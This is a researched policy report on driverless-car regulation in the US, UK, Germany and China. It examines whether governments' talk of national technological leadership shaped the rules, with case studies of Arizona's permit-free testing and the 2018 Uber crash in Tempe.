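# How national leadership rhetoric shaped safety rules for driverless cars, and what that suggests for frontier AI

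## How driverless cars are approved, monitored and insured

A driverless car is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do all the driving, including steering, braking and watching for hazards. Google began testing such cars on Californian roads in 2009, and several companies now sell rides in them. Governments in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Germany have justified policies by arguing that their country must lead in this technology or must not fall behind. Similar rhetoric now surrounds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Leadership rhetoric could change the rules for driverless cars on who may test a car, which vehicle standards its maker may leave unmet, what the operator must report after a crash, and who pays for an injury. We need to know what these rules do before we can judge whether the rhetoric changed them.

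### Who is driving

Regulators in most countries use terms from SAE International, an engineering society that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021) defines the levels by the roles that designers expect the human and the system to play. Only levels 2 to 5 matter for driverless-car law.

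At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed at the same time, while the human watches the road throughout. A chart in SAE International's *SAE Update* (2022) gives the example of lane centring combined with adaptive cruise control. On a motorway, these features keep the car in its lane and hold its distance from the car in front, but the person behind the wheel is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over on request. The chart's example is a "traffic jam chauffeur", which drives in slow traffic until the queue clears and the driver has to resume.

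A local driverless taxi is the standard example of Level 4. It works only within limits, but nobody has to take over within them, so the designers may leave out the steering wheel and pedals. No company offers a Level 5 taxi, which would work without those limits and could take a passenger from a city flat to a mountain village in a snowstorm.

The important legal boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Level 2 is driver assistance, while Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal vehicle safety regulator, explains the difference to the public in terms of who drives and who monitors. At Level 2, it tells the motorist, "You Drive, You Monitor", whereas at Level 4 the system drives and the motorist rides.

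An SAE level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car may run at Level 2 on one road and Level 4 on another. The feature's design determines the human's role, whatever the human actually does. A motorist who stops watching the road with cruise control on is neglecting the role of driver, but still has it. A company that labels its product Level 2 is therefore also saying that the driver must watch the road. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, some companies have wrongly filed crashes of Level 2 cars as crashes of automated driving systems, and the reverse.

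Levels 3 and 4 mean little without the operating conditions (the "operational design domain"), which are the roads, speeds, weather and areas in which the system is able or allowed to drive. For example, Modern Robotics' *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) reported that Motional began driverless rides there in December 2026 with pick-up points on the Strip, in the Downtown district and at one shopping area, but that its cars do not yet go to the airport. Regulators can also use operating conditions to widen approval in stages, allowing slow daytime driving in one district first and adding night, rain or faster roads later. Two countries that both "allow driverless cars" may therefore permit very different kinds of driving.

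### Before, during and after

The law can intervene before a driverless car goes on the road, while it is operating, and after it has hurt someone.

Before a driverless car is allowed on the road, regulators usually control it through permits, type approval and exemptions. A permit lets a company test or operate in a given place, often at first with a safety driver, a trained person in the test vehicle who must take over when the system fails. Type approval is an authority's consent to a vehicle design before the vehicle goes on sale. An exemption is official permission to use a vehicle that does not meet a stated safety standard. A company must apply for any of these and wait for a decision, so companies in a hurry, and politicians who want their country to be first, tend to complain about this stage more than the others.

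Once a driverless car is on the road, the regulator depends on information about it. In the United States, the federal Standing General Order of 2021 requires named companies to report certain crashes, and a report may lead to an investigation and then a recall. In a recall, the manufacturer must tell owners about a safety defect and fix it, usually free of charge. The fix for driving software is often an update. NHTSA (2016) explains that this duty also covers equipment that no federal standard covers, which matters for driving software. The Associated Press, in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), reported that NHTSA had responded with investigations and recalls when automated cars passed school buses or got in the way of emergency crews.

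An authority that has granted a permit can suspend it. German law also requires a "technical supervisor" to monitor a Level 4 vehicle, which needs no driver on board, and to deactivate it if it gets into difficulty, according to *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the international law firm CMS. The federal authority may collect data from the vehicle's owner to check that the vehicle is operating safely.

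When a driverless car causes harm, liability law determines who pays, and insurance makes it more likely that they can. Ordinary crash claims depend on whether a human driver was careless. Without a driver, an American claimant may instead seek compensation from the manufacturer, the software developer, a sensor supplier or even a network operator, as the law firm Dentons notes in its *Guide to Autonomous Vehicles in the US* (2026). In Germany, the vehicle's holder, roughly its registered keeper, must compensate victims even without proof of fault (strict liability) and must carry the same compulsory insurance as the holder of any other car. American states set their own insurance minimums. Alabama, for instance, requires proof of at least $100,000 in liability cover for a fully autonomous vehicle, which Dentons describes as roughly what an ordinary car needs. These rules can affect safety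 even though they don't stop a car from launching, because a company that expects to pay for crashes has a reason to prevent them.

### One robotaxi under two systems

Suppose a company has built a small electric robotaxi with four seats and no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and wants to carry paying passengers in Austin and Hamburg.

For Austin, the company's own engineers first test the vehicle against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the company then self-certifies that the vehicle complies. NHTSA does not approve the vehicle or issue a sticker. It has run compliance tests since 1968, and it investigates suspected problems.

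The engineers soon reach the federal brake standard, which was written for cars with human drivers. It requires a foot control, and this robotaxi has none. The company has two ways forward, and in 2026 two real companies each took a different one.

In July 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, an exemption it had requested, which allowed it to charge for rides once it also had state and local approval. The Associated Press reported a limit of 2,500 vehicles over two years, while *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026) reported 2,500 a year, which matches the general ceiling in the federal statute.

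Tesla certified its two-seat Cybercab as compliant with every applicable standard, without requesting an exemption, and put a small number into service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit will examine, among other questions, how far Tesla relied on a judgement that certain standards do not apply to such a car. A week later the agency sent Tesla 21 requests, to be answered under oath, on matters such as the foot brake, the mirrors and turn signals that cancel when a steering wheel rotates. Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October. The public version of its reply is a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*.

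Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, points out that self-certification is the normal American mechanism, and that the dispute is over whether it covers a car without the controls that the standards specify. The two routes still differ in practice. Zoox had to put a case to the regulator, which critics could attack, whereas Tesla's critics have only one sentence to examine. The general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, complained that Zoox's case made promises without data to support them.

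Once the federal question is settled or at least postponed, the company seeks whatever permission Texas requires before opening to the public.

Before a company can sell or operate a driverless car in Hamburg, it must apply to an approval authority, in Germany the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), which must see the design tested and approve it. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this prior approval with American practice. A specialist testing body usually does much of the assessment, and the authority makes the decision. Once the design is certified, the factory may build copies, subject to checks that they match the approved type. Other member states generally accept an approval granted under the European Union's common rules.

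The safety requirements for makers of driverless cars are becoming more uniform. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global requirements for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main ones. The maker needs an audited safety management system covering the product's whole life. It must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and the driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The car must record safety data, and the maker must keep monitoring and reporting its performance after launch.

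UN Regulation 185 is the version of the new rules for countries that use type approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers. UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027, which better fits the six months states have to object to this type of UN regulation. The EU and Germany already had their own rules for automated vehicles.

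The German approval has one more stage. The responsible state authority, here Hamburg's, must approve the area where the robotaxi will operate, and the company must appoint its technical supervisor.

The missing steering wheel causes problems in Europe too, because the older UN regulations were also written for vehicles with drivers. The forum amended about 90 of them at a single session so that they still apply to vehicles without driver controls. NHTSA is revising its standards piecemeal. In September 2025 it began several revisions, covering items such as windshields and lamps, and in June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only a computer can drive.

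Where no rule covers a vehicle's technology, a company can generally operate it in the United States but not in Europe. Motional's robotaxi, for example, is a Hyundai Ioniq 5, a production car with the usual controls, so the US brake standard is no obstacle. Sidley noted in March 2026 that there was no federal regulation for the automated driving system itself. A missing brake pedal therefore raises a federal question before launch, but the driving software in a car with ordinary controls does not. NHTSA can deal with bad driving only afterwards, as a defect. In Europe, the authority cannot approve what no rule covers, apart from narrow exceptions for new technology.

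To get driverless cars on the road quickly, the US government can therefore waive or delete a standard, while the German government has to write a law, which will come with conditions. The same rhetoric should lead to fewer rules in the United States and more in Germany, even if both governments cared equally about safety.

### Who decides

In the United States, the federal regulator, NHTSA, traditionally regulates the design and performance of vehicles, while the states regulate human drivers and the operation of vehicles on their roads. This division worked well enough when the driver was separate from the car. In a driverless car, the driver is part of the vehicle, so both levels of government can plausibly claim authority over it. Congress could settle the matter by barring states from making their own rules (pre-emption), but Dentons found in early 2026 that Congress had still passed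 no comprehensive law and that pre-emption was one of the issues holding one up.

The other three countries divide the work along different lines.

| Jurisdiction | The vehicle | Its operation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NHTSA writes standards, grants exemptions and can order recalls; makers certify their own vehicles | States decide who may test or carry passengers and set insurance rules; some give cities a say |
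| United Kingdom | The Department for Transport sets the rules; its Vehicle Certification Agency approves designs and its Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency oversees recalls | The Department for Transport authorises self-driving vehicles and permits passenger services; local licensing authorities must consent to taxi-like ones |
| Germany | The KBA approves vehicles, within EU rules, and issues test permits | State authorities approve each operating area |
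| China | The industry ministry admits models to the market and drafts national standards | The public security ministry handles registration and traffic law, the transport ministry commercial services; cities choose roads and run pilots |

China's row is the most likely to change. The industry ministry is drafting mandatory national standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, with more detailed technical requirements than the UN text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

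### Where driverless cars run in late 2026

Driverless taxis now operate in the United States, but only in some cities (Domonoske and Schmitz, 2026, *Are robotaxis finally here?*). Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the industry and operates in several of them. Zoox, which started with free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco, has carried more than half a million people. Tesla's Cybercab runs in Austin. The newest arrival is Motional, a Hyundai company, whose cars now serve Uber customers in Las Vegas with nobody at the wheel (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*). In March, those cars still had a person in the driver's seat.

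Germany has had a legal framework for Level 4 since 2021, but CMS describes the country's passenger services as pilots: automated shuttles in public transport around Darmstadt, and a ride-pooling trial in Hamburg by Moia, a Volkswagen company. In China, the technology company Baidu began charging for driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022. In Britain, where paid services came later, Uber and the London company Wayve announced in June 2025 that they would try out driverless rides in the city.

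## What governments said about leading, and how to tell whether it changed the rules

Ministers in all four countries have described driverless cars as a contest between nations, but they have had different ideas about how to win it. One idea is to remove rules, because companies will test and launch wherever the law restricts them least. Another is to be the first to pass a complete law, because companies and investors will go where they know what they must prove and who pays after a crash. These ideas should produce different rules, but governments have often promised both in the same announcement.

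### The official claims

The bluntest statement came from Sean Duffy, the US Transportation Secretary, who said on 24 April 2025 that the country was "in a race with China to out-innovate". He was unveiling a federal framework for driverless cars, which he promised would "slash red tape" and bring the country closer to "a single national standard", according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle Framework* (2025). Slashing red tape plainly means trying to lead by removing rules. The single standard is harder to classify. It might mean a full federal law on driverless cars, or it might only stop states from writing their own rules, with Washington adding few. The department also said that it would keep compulsory crash reporting in a reduced form.

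British governments have talked this way for longer. *Building the UK vision of a driverless future* (Tennant, Howard and Stares, 2021) recounts how ministers gave a "green light" to road testing in February 2015 under the headline "UK to lead development of driverless car technology". The 2017 industrial strategy promised that Britain would become "a world leader in shaping the future of mobility". The change to a Labour government made little difference. In June 2025 its Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, brought forward pilots of taxi- and bus-like services without a safety driver by a year, to spring 2026. The government's press release, *Driving innovation* (2025), said companies could start before the full Automated Vehicles Act took effect in the second half of 2027, while also calling the new legislation "one of the most robust in the world".

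Since 2021 British ministers have used economic forecasts to support the claim that the UK leads. In January of that year the government published a forecast that the market for connected and automated vehicles could be worth £41.7 billion by 2035, with nearly 40,000 new jobs, and said the forecast "cements the UK as a world-leader". A 2022 policy paper, republished by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, gave the figures as £42 billion and 38,000 jobs and used the phrase "global science superpower". By June 2025 ministers were saying that the industry would "add £42 billion to the UK economy".

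In Connected Places Catapult's *Market Forecast For Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, which the government's own driverless-car unit commissioned, £41.7 billion is actually the total sale price of all such vehicles sold in Britain in 2035, including their seats and wheels. Some of that money would go to foreign manufacturers. Connected Places Catapult estimated that British firms would add £6.3 billion in value for the vehicles and £2.7 billion for the driving technology. The jobs figure is sounder. It consists of 23,400 jobs in making the technology and 14,600 in its supply chain, and leaves out jobs in building the vehicles themselves, which would displace jobs in building ordinary cars.

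In all three main scenarios, the forecasters also assumed that Britain and the rest of Europe would take up the technology ahead of North America. When they instead assumed that North America would pull ahead after 2025, their forecast for British sales in 2035 fell to £17.8 billion. The figure ministers gave as a reason to lead was therefore based on the assumption that Europe would lead.

In 2021 the German Federal Government claimed in *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice* that its new legislation would be the first in the world to "permit self-driving vehicles in regular operation" throughout a country. Five years later Germany's passenger services were still pilots, so it had been first to pass a law but not first to build a working industry. The government also said that Germany, as an exporting nation, had an interest in international rules, which gave it a commercial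 reason to write a law that other countries might copy.

The German case also shows that a complete law can loosen a rule. The 2017 Act on Automated Driving allowed a car to take over the driving in some circumstances but still required a driver at all times. The 2021 law replaced that requirement with the technical supervisor, the state-approved operating areas, and new duties for makers and owners. Whether the wish to be first made German law stricter therefore depends on which part of the law one looks at.

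Chinese planners have written more about catching up and then setting the standard than about being ahead. The stated purpose of the Chinese government's *智能汽车关键技术产业化实施方案* (2017), a plan for bringing intelligent-vehicle technology into production, was the industry's "core competitiveness." In another car-industry plan, translated by the Japanese technology agency NEDO, officials expected connected vehicles to be a breakthrough that would let China catch up and overtake. NEDO found that in many plans since 2015, officials admitted that China lagged in sensors and vehicle chips and said they wanted the country to make its own.

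Beijing mixed the two forms early. A draft national strategy of January 2018 called for officials to remove regulatory obstacles to market access and build a "secure and controllable" safety management system, according to USITO's *NDRC Releases Intelligent Vehicle Innovation and Development Strategy*. The final version, which 11 ministerial-level bodies issued in February 2020, gave law and standards much more prominence. Li (2020), in *Smart vehicle strategy set to put China strides ahead*, reported that China would "basically finish" its own standards for technology, legislation and supervision by 2025 and complete the whole system between 2035 and 2050. China also planned to have Level 3 cars in mass production and Level 4 cars in commercial use in certain circumstances by 2025. The standards have run late, and in 2026 the industry ministry was still drafting the mandatory ones for Levels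 3 and 4.

Later Chinese plans kept this ambition, and cities adopted it too. In October 2020, China's State Council wrote of moving from a big car-making nation to a strong one in *新エネルギー自動車産業発展計画* (2020, cited in Japanese translation), its plan for electric and other new energy vehicles. Two years later, in *重庆市建设世界级智能网联新能源汽车产业集群发展规划* (2022), the Chongqing Municipal People's Government set out to build a "world-class" cluster of connected-vehicle firms. Such a plan puts a city in competition with other Chinese cities as much as with America.

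### What researchers found in the documents

Three groups of researchers have studied this language systematically, and none of them found that it leads to one kind of rule.

Mladenović, Stead and colleagues (2020), in *Sociotechnical imaginaries of connected and automated vehicle technology*, compared 28 national policy documents from 2013 to 2019: 11 from Finland, 11 from the United Kingdom and six from Germany. In each, they looked at what the technology was supposed to do for the country, what the government proposed to regulate, and whom it put in charge. They use "sociotechnical imaginary" to mean a shared picture of a desirable future around which a nation organises a technical project.

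The Finnish, British and German governments all tied driverless cars to economic growth and competition between nations, and each looked for something its country could lead in. Their concerns differed. Finnish officials wanted a niche among much larger powers and treated growth as a matter of national survival. British officials wanted foreign investment and skilled jobs, while German officials wanted to keep their car industry's existing position.

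Finland, the United Kingdom and Germany differed much more in their rules than in what they said about leading. Finland allowed trials on its entire road network. The United Kingdom relied on a code of practice for trials and kept crash claims within its existing motor insurance scheme. Germany required a recorder in the car to help settle who was liable, doubled the maximum liability limits, and set up an ethics commission that produced 20 guidelines. Mladenović and colleagues describe both the United Kingdom and Germany as trying to keep up an image of global leadership, so their rules should have been more similar if the wish to lead had determined them. Their legal traditions and industries probably account for more of the difference. However, every country in the sample wanted to lead, so the comparison cannot show what the rules would have been without that wish.

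Tennant and colleagues examined a single debate in much finer detail. In 2016 the Science and Technology Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, held an inquiry into driverless vehicles. For the study, two people marked which of 64 themes appeared in each of the 3,350 paragraphs about road vehicles in the evidence, the committee's report and the government's reply. They had first tried this on 61 paragraphs and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

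Contributors mentioned risks more often than benefits, in 42% of paragraphs against 34%. But they nearly always treated risks as obstacles to overcome so that driverless cars could arrive. Only 2% of paragraphs suggested that the cars might not be desirable at all. Regulators' role in helping technology along came up in 809 paragraphs, and their role in protecting the public came up in 256.

Tennant and colleagues also link talk of a race to reluctance to regulate early. For example, a trade body called SmarterUK warned the committee against legislating too quickly for such a young industry. This is the most direct evidence in any of the three studies that leadership rhetoric discourages rules, but the same data contain evidence for the opposite, because people who wanted Britain to lead also asked for some laws. The most common specific theme, found in 827 paragraphs, was that regulators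 should define the legal framework. Insurers and lawyers pressed for this because nobody could sell an insurance policy without knowing who was liable. Parliament passed an insurance law for automated vehicles in 2018, the year after the inquiry ended.

The 2% figure measures opinion among interested parties, not a cross-section of the public. Many contributors received government funding for their work on driverless cars. The committee's call for evidence opened by restating the government's aim of making the UK a world leader. One committee member, Lord Hennessy, complained that the inquiry would attract "evangelists for the future".

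In China, talk of leading went along with official caution. *Governance of Emerging Autonomous Driving Development in China* (Xue, Xu and Mullen, 2020) examined national policy documents, company websites and press reports. It found that legislation lagged behind the technology and the government's responses were mostly conservative, while companies pushed ahead and lobbied for policy. The study predates most of China's commercial driverless services, but it suggests that a government can announce an ambitious strategy without opening its roads to driverless cars.

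### Who says that a lead is at stake

Much of the pressure comes from outside government. In KPMG's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Mike Hawes, head of the British motor industry's trade body, wrote that the UK could "stay ahead in the race" with "continued and increased support from government". Ten years later he welcomed the faster British pilot schemes as a way to "remain a world leader".

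Four days after Duffy's speech, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, published *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles* (Loyola, 2025), which begins by quoting him. Loyola argues that America leads "for now" but is starting to fall behind. As evidence of the lead, he cites an estimated 136,000 American patents, with China close behind, and some 400 companies in North America. He sees a threat to that lead in China's 16,000 test licences and the nine Chinese carmakers with permission to run Level 3 systems on restricted roads. He also argues that the country that wins the commercial race will probably lead in military uses such as supply convoys.

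These figures measure activity, and some are unreliable. Loyola gives the length of China's test roads as 3,200 kilometres in one place and 32,000 in another. He also writes that driverless cars may use American public roads only under exemptions from the vehicle standards, which is not true of cars with ordinary controls. Although he advocates deregulation, he also partly wants a complete law. He advises American policymakers to study Germany's law and ordinance carefully, and he praises Britain for building a national framework.

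The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that studies technological rivalry with China, is gloomier. SCSP's *The Autonomous Vehicle Crossroads* describes driverless cars as a race that the United States is "currently losing to China". Its scorecard puts America ahead in innovation and China ahead in industrial capacity, talent and national leverage, which includes government support. It rates the fifth category, the market, as contested, although the summary describes America as falling behind there too.

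SCSP has harder evidence than Heritage. It estimates that a Chinese robotaxi costs about $40,000 to build and an American one $130,000 to $200,000, and that China makes over 90% of the world's lidar, the laser sensors that many driverless cars use to measure distance. But a safety regulator can do little about either, since waiving a brake standard, for example, does not make sensors cheaper. Only SCSP's complaint that 31 states have their own policies concerns the rules.

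Analysts also disagree about who is ahead. SCSP counted roughly 149 million autonomous miles for Chinese operators and 106 million for American ones, but ChinaTalk's *Is China Cooking Waymo?* points out that companies mix supervised with driverless miles and disclose them unevenly. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (June 2026) reported on a rival index, built with a proprietary algorithm, that puts Waymo clearly first and three Chinese companies next. America has the leading company and China may have the larger industry, so officials in either country can truthfully claim to be winning or losing, depending on which comparison they cite.

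### Four questions to ask of each rule

To find out whether leadership rhetoric changed a rule, we can ask four questions:

1. Did the rhetoric come before the decision?
2. Did officials cite it as the reason?
3. Did comparable places without the rhetoric act differently?
4. Does another cause, such as lobbying, cost, maturing technology or a crash, explain the change equally well?

Timing is the easiest to check, but it proves little. British ministers have claimed leadership since at least 2015, so every British rule on driverless cars since then has followed such a claim. Improvements in the technology also give ministers reason to claim leadership and to regulate at about the same time, without one necessarily causing the other. Duffy and Alexander both made their statements while announcing decisions that their departments must already have taken. Timing is mainly useful for ruling out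 rhetoric as the cause of a change that officials had settled on before anyone mentioned a race.

The reason officials give for a rule is better evidence, but still weak. Officials choose reasons that will persuade, and rivalry with China may persuade a legislator who has no interest in rules about brake pedals. The reason is stronger evidence when it appears in internal working papers, or when officials cite it for a specific clause rather than a whole programme.

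Comparison is the most important part of testing whether talk of leading changed the rules, and the hardest to arrange, because almost every government with a car industry says it wants to lead. One solution is to compare places that expressed that ambition more or less forcefully. American states are useful for this because they share a federal regulator and often the same companies, and Arizona openly courted firms that found California too strict. Another solution is to compare different rules within one country. If ministers constantly talk about leading, and the permit rules change but the liability rules do not, the rhetoric cannot be the whole explanation.

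Governments' own statements often contain evidence of other causes. The German Federal Government said its 2021 law carried out a promise in the coalition agreement, the programme the governing parties had negotiated before taking office. In Britain, the self-driving company Oxa said in the press release announcing the faster pilots that it had been asking for a quicker regime since 2024. Lobbying is hard to classify because lobbyists use leadership rhetoric themselves. If a company tells a minister that the country will fall behind and the minister agrees, the rhetoric may be why the lobbying worked. Lobbying counts as a separate cause only if the company would have succeeded without that argument.

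An invented case shows how the questions work together. Suppose that in January Arvia's transport minister declares that the country must have driverless taxis before its neighbours do. In April the ministry abolishes the rule that every test car must carry a safety driver. In its explanatory note, it gives "Arvia's leading position" as the reason. The rhetoric came first and officials cited it, so a journalist might reasonably write that the race with its neighbours led Arvia to drop the safety-driver rule.

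The same company tests the same cars on similar roads in two neighbouring countries, Corland and Delmar, whose governments have never spoken of a race. Both also stopped requiring a safety driver that year. The rule changed in all three countries because the company's software had become good enough to drive alone, not because of the rhetoric.

But Corland and Delmar each required the company to first complete 500,000 kilometres without a serious fault, and Arvia required nothing. The software was the same in all three countries, so it cannot explain the difference. Lobbying cannot explain it either, if the company argued equally hard against the threshold in all three capitals. The rhetoric is then the most likely cause of the missing condition, though we should still check whether Arvia's ministry had no engineers who could verify the driving records.

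So the rhetoric probably had no effect on the safeguard in the headline but removed one that the headline didn't mention. That doesn't mean Arvia's roads became more dangerous, since the company might have met the threshold anyway.

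## Testing permits in competing US states

In 2014, California adopted rules requiring a permit to test driverless cars. Neighbouring Arizona required no permit and advertised this. The comparison isn't perfect, because Californian officials also wanted to attract the industry, but it comes closer than most to showing what happens when one government promotes its light regulation.

### How Uber came to Arizona

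On 25 August 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an executive order telling state agencies to support the testing and operation of self-driving cars on public roads. According to the Department of Energy's summary, *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, a licensed driver authorised by the company had to monitor the car but did not have to be inside it, and the company did not have to apply to anyone. The order also created an oversight committee, which 12 News, a Phoenix television station, found had met only once, in August 2016.

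California required much more. A company with a permit had to report every crash and every time a person took over from the software, and the public could read the reports (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*). On 14 December 2016 Uber launched self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit, although 20 other companies had one. It argued that its cars were not "autonomous vehicles" under Californian law because a trained person had to watch them constantly. In effect, Uber was claiming that the cars offered only driver assistance, yet it promoted them as "self-driving". When witnesses caught its cars running red lights, Uber cited one of the incidents as proof that the cars needed a human monitor and so did not require a permit.

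A week after the launch, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the registrations of all 16 cars because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles. But the DMV's director promised to speed up a permit application from Uber, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet* reported that Uber could be back on the road in 72 hours with a permit. Uber declined to apply and sent cars to Arizona on a lorry.

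Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed Uber's self-driving cars at the state Capitol. He said in a statement that California "puts the brakes on innovation and change" while Arizona was paving the way for new technology, according to Jefferson Public Radio's later report *Arizona Governor Helped Make State 'Wild West' For Driverless Cars*. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona*, issued on 22 December 2016, named one of the state's attractions: "there are no special permits or licensing required".

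Arizona already had no permit requirement when it won Uber from California, so it did not scrap one to attract the company. The governor's order was 16 months old by then, and Uber had told his office in August 2016 that it was about to start testing in the state. The rivalry with California turned the lack of a permit into a selling point, which probably made it harder for Arizona to introduce one later.

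In August 2016, an Uber executive emailed one of Governor Ducey's aides to say that tests would start that weekend and to ask for "someone discreet" in the Phoenix police whom Uber could inform. After the fatal crash in Tempe in March 2018, the Guardian said that this and other emails showed Uber and the governor collaborating on secret tests. The governor's office replied that Arizona's testing had been "anything but a secret", since Ducey had signed his order a year before the email. It added that his suspension of Uber's tests after the crash showed he would hold companies accountable.

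12 News largely accepted the first point. Everyone knew the cars were there, but Arizona did not require companies to report how well the cars drove, so the state had no routine way to find out how much companies differed. The station cited a New York Times report that Uber was missing its Arizona target of 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver, while Waymo's cars averaged 5,600. Companies may count interventions differently, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

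### Stricter rules for empty cars

On 1 March 2018, Ducey issued a new order to advance Arizona's position "as a national leader", according to the announcement carried by Yuma News Now. Despite this language, the order was stricter than the old one. A company whose cars drove with nobody inside now had to submit a written statement that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, satisfied state registration and insurance rules, and would reach a safe state, such as a complete stop, if the driving system failed. If a company did not submit the statement, the transport department could order it to stop operating the cars immediately.

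Phoenix New Times' *New Rules* described the order as the end of Arizona's time as the "Wild West" of self-driving tests. Ducey's chief of staff, Kirk Adams, attributed the order to advances in the technology and to new federal guidelines issued the previous autumn. The newspaper noted that journalists had also been asking about the missing rules. These causes explain the new conditions better than the wish to lead does, although that wish evidently did not stop the state from imposing them.

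The order's conditions were weak because the department had no process for checking companies' statements, and a company could submit one up to 60 days after it began testing. The order added no requirements for cars with a safety driver. Uber always used safety drivers, so it submitted no statement. Seventeen days after the order, one of Uber's cars hit and killed a pedestrian.

### The crash in Tempe

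The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's own data to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules. At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 was travelling along North Mill Avenue in Tempe at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Uber's automated driving system had been in control for 19 minutes, with a safety driver behind the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

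| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar; predicted no path into the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Switched between those two predictions |
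| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Found her partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Found her fully in the car's path, too late to steer around; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Handed over control as the safety driver turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

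The sensors detected the woman from about 350 feet away, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no past movement, even though she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed the system to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. The system could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company's safety drivers told investigators that they had come across jaywalkers during tests.

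Uber's engineers had built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over, but it did not warn the driver when the wait began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if braking at up to 7 metres per second squared would prevent the collision entirely. Braking within that limit could not prevent this collision, so the car did not brake hard even to soften the impact. Police tests showed that the car could have braked at about 9 metres per second squared on that road.

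The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but that system switched off whenever Uber's was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

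Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at about 44 mph, just above the 43 mph limit up to which Volvo designed the system to protect pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed track with a dummy and a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. The two systems could then run together, so Uber's engineers were able to solve the problem that Uber had avoided by switching off the safeguard.

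With the Volvo's braking off, the only safeguard left was the person behind the wheel. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, reasoning that a new tablet made recording easier and that it could run more cars with the same staff. The safety driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice if she stopped watching.

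A television programme was streaming on the safety driver's phone throughout the trip on the night of the crash. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the final three minutes she looked down 23 times. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no activity.

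The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It also found that the street was considerably brighter than it looked in the car's video and that nothing blocked the view. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief had said, based on the car's videos, that a human driver would have struggled to avoid it too.

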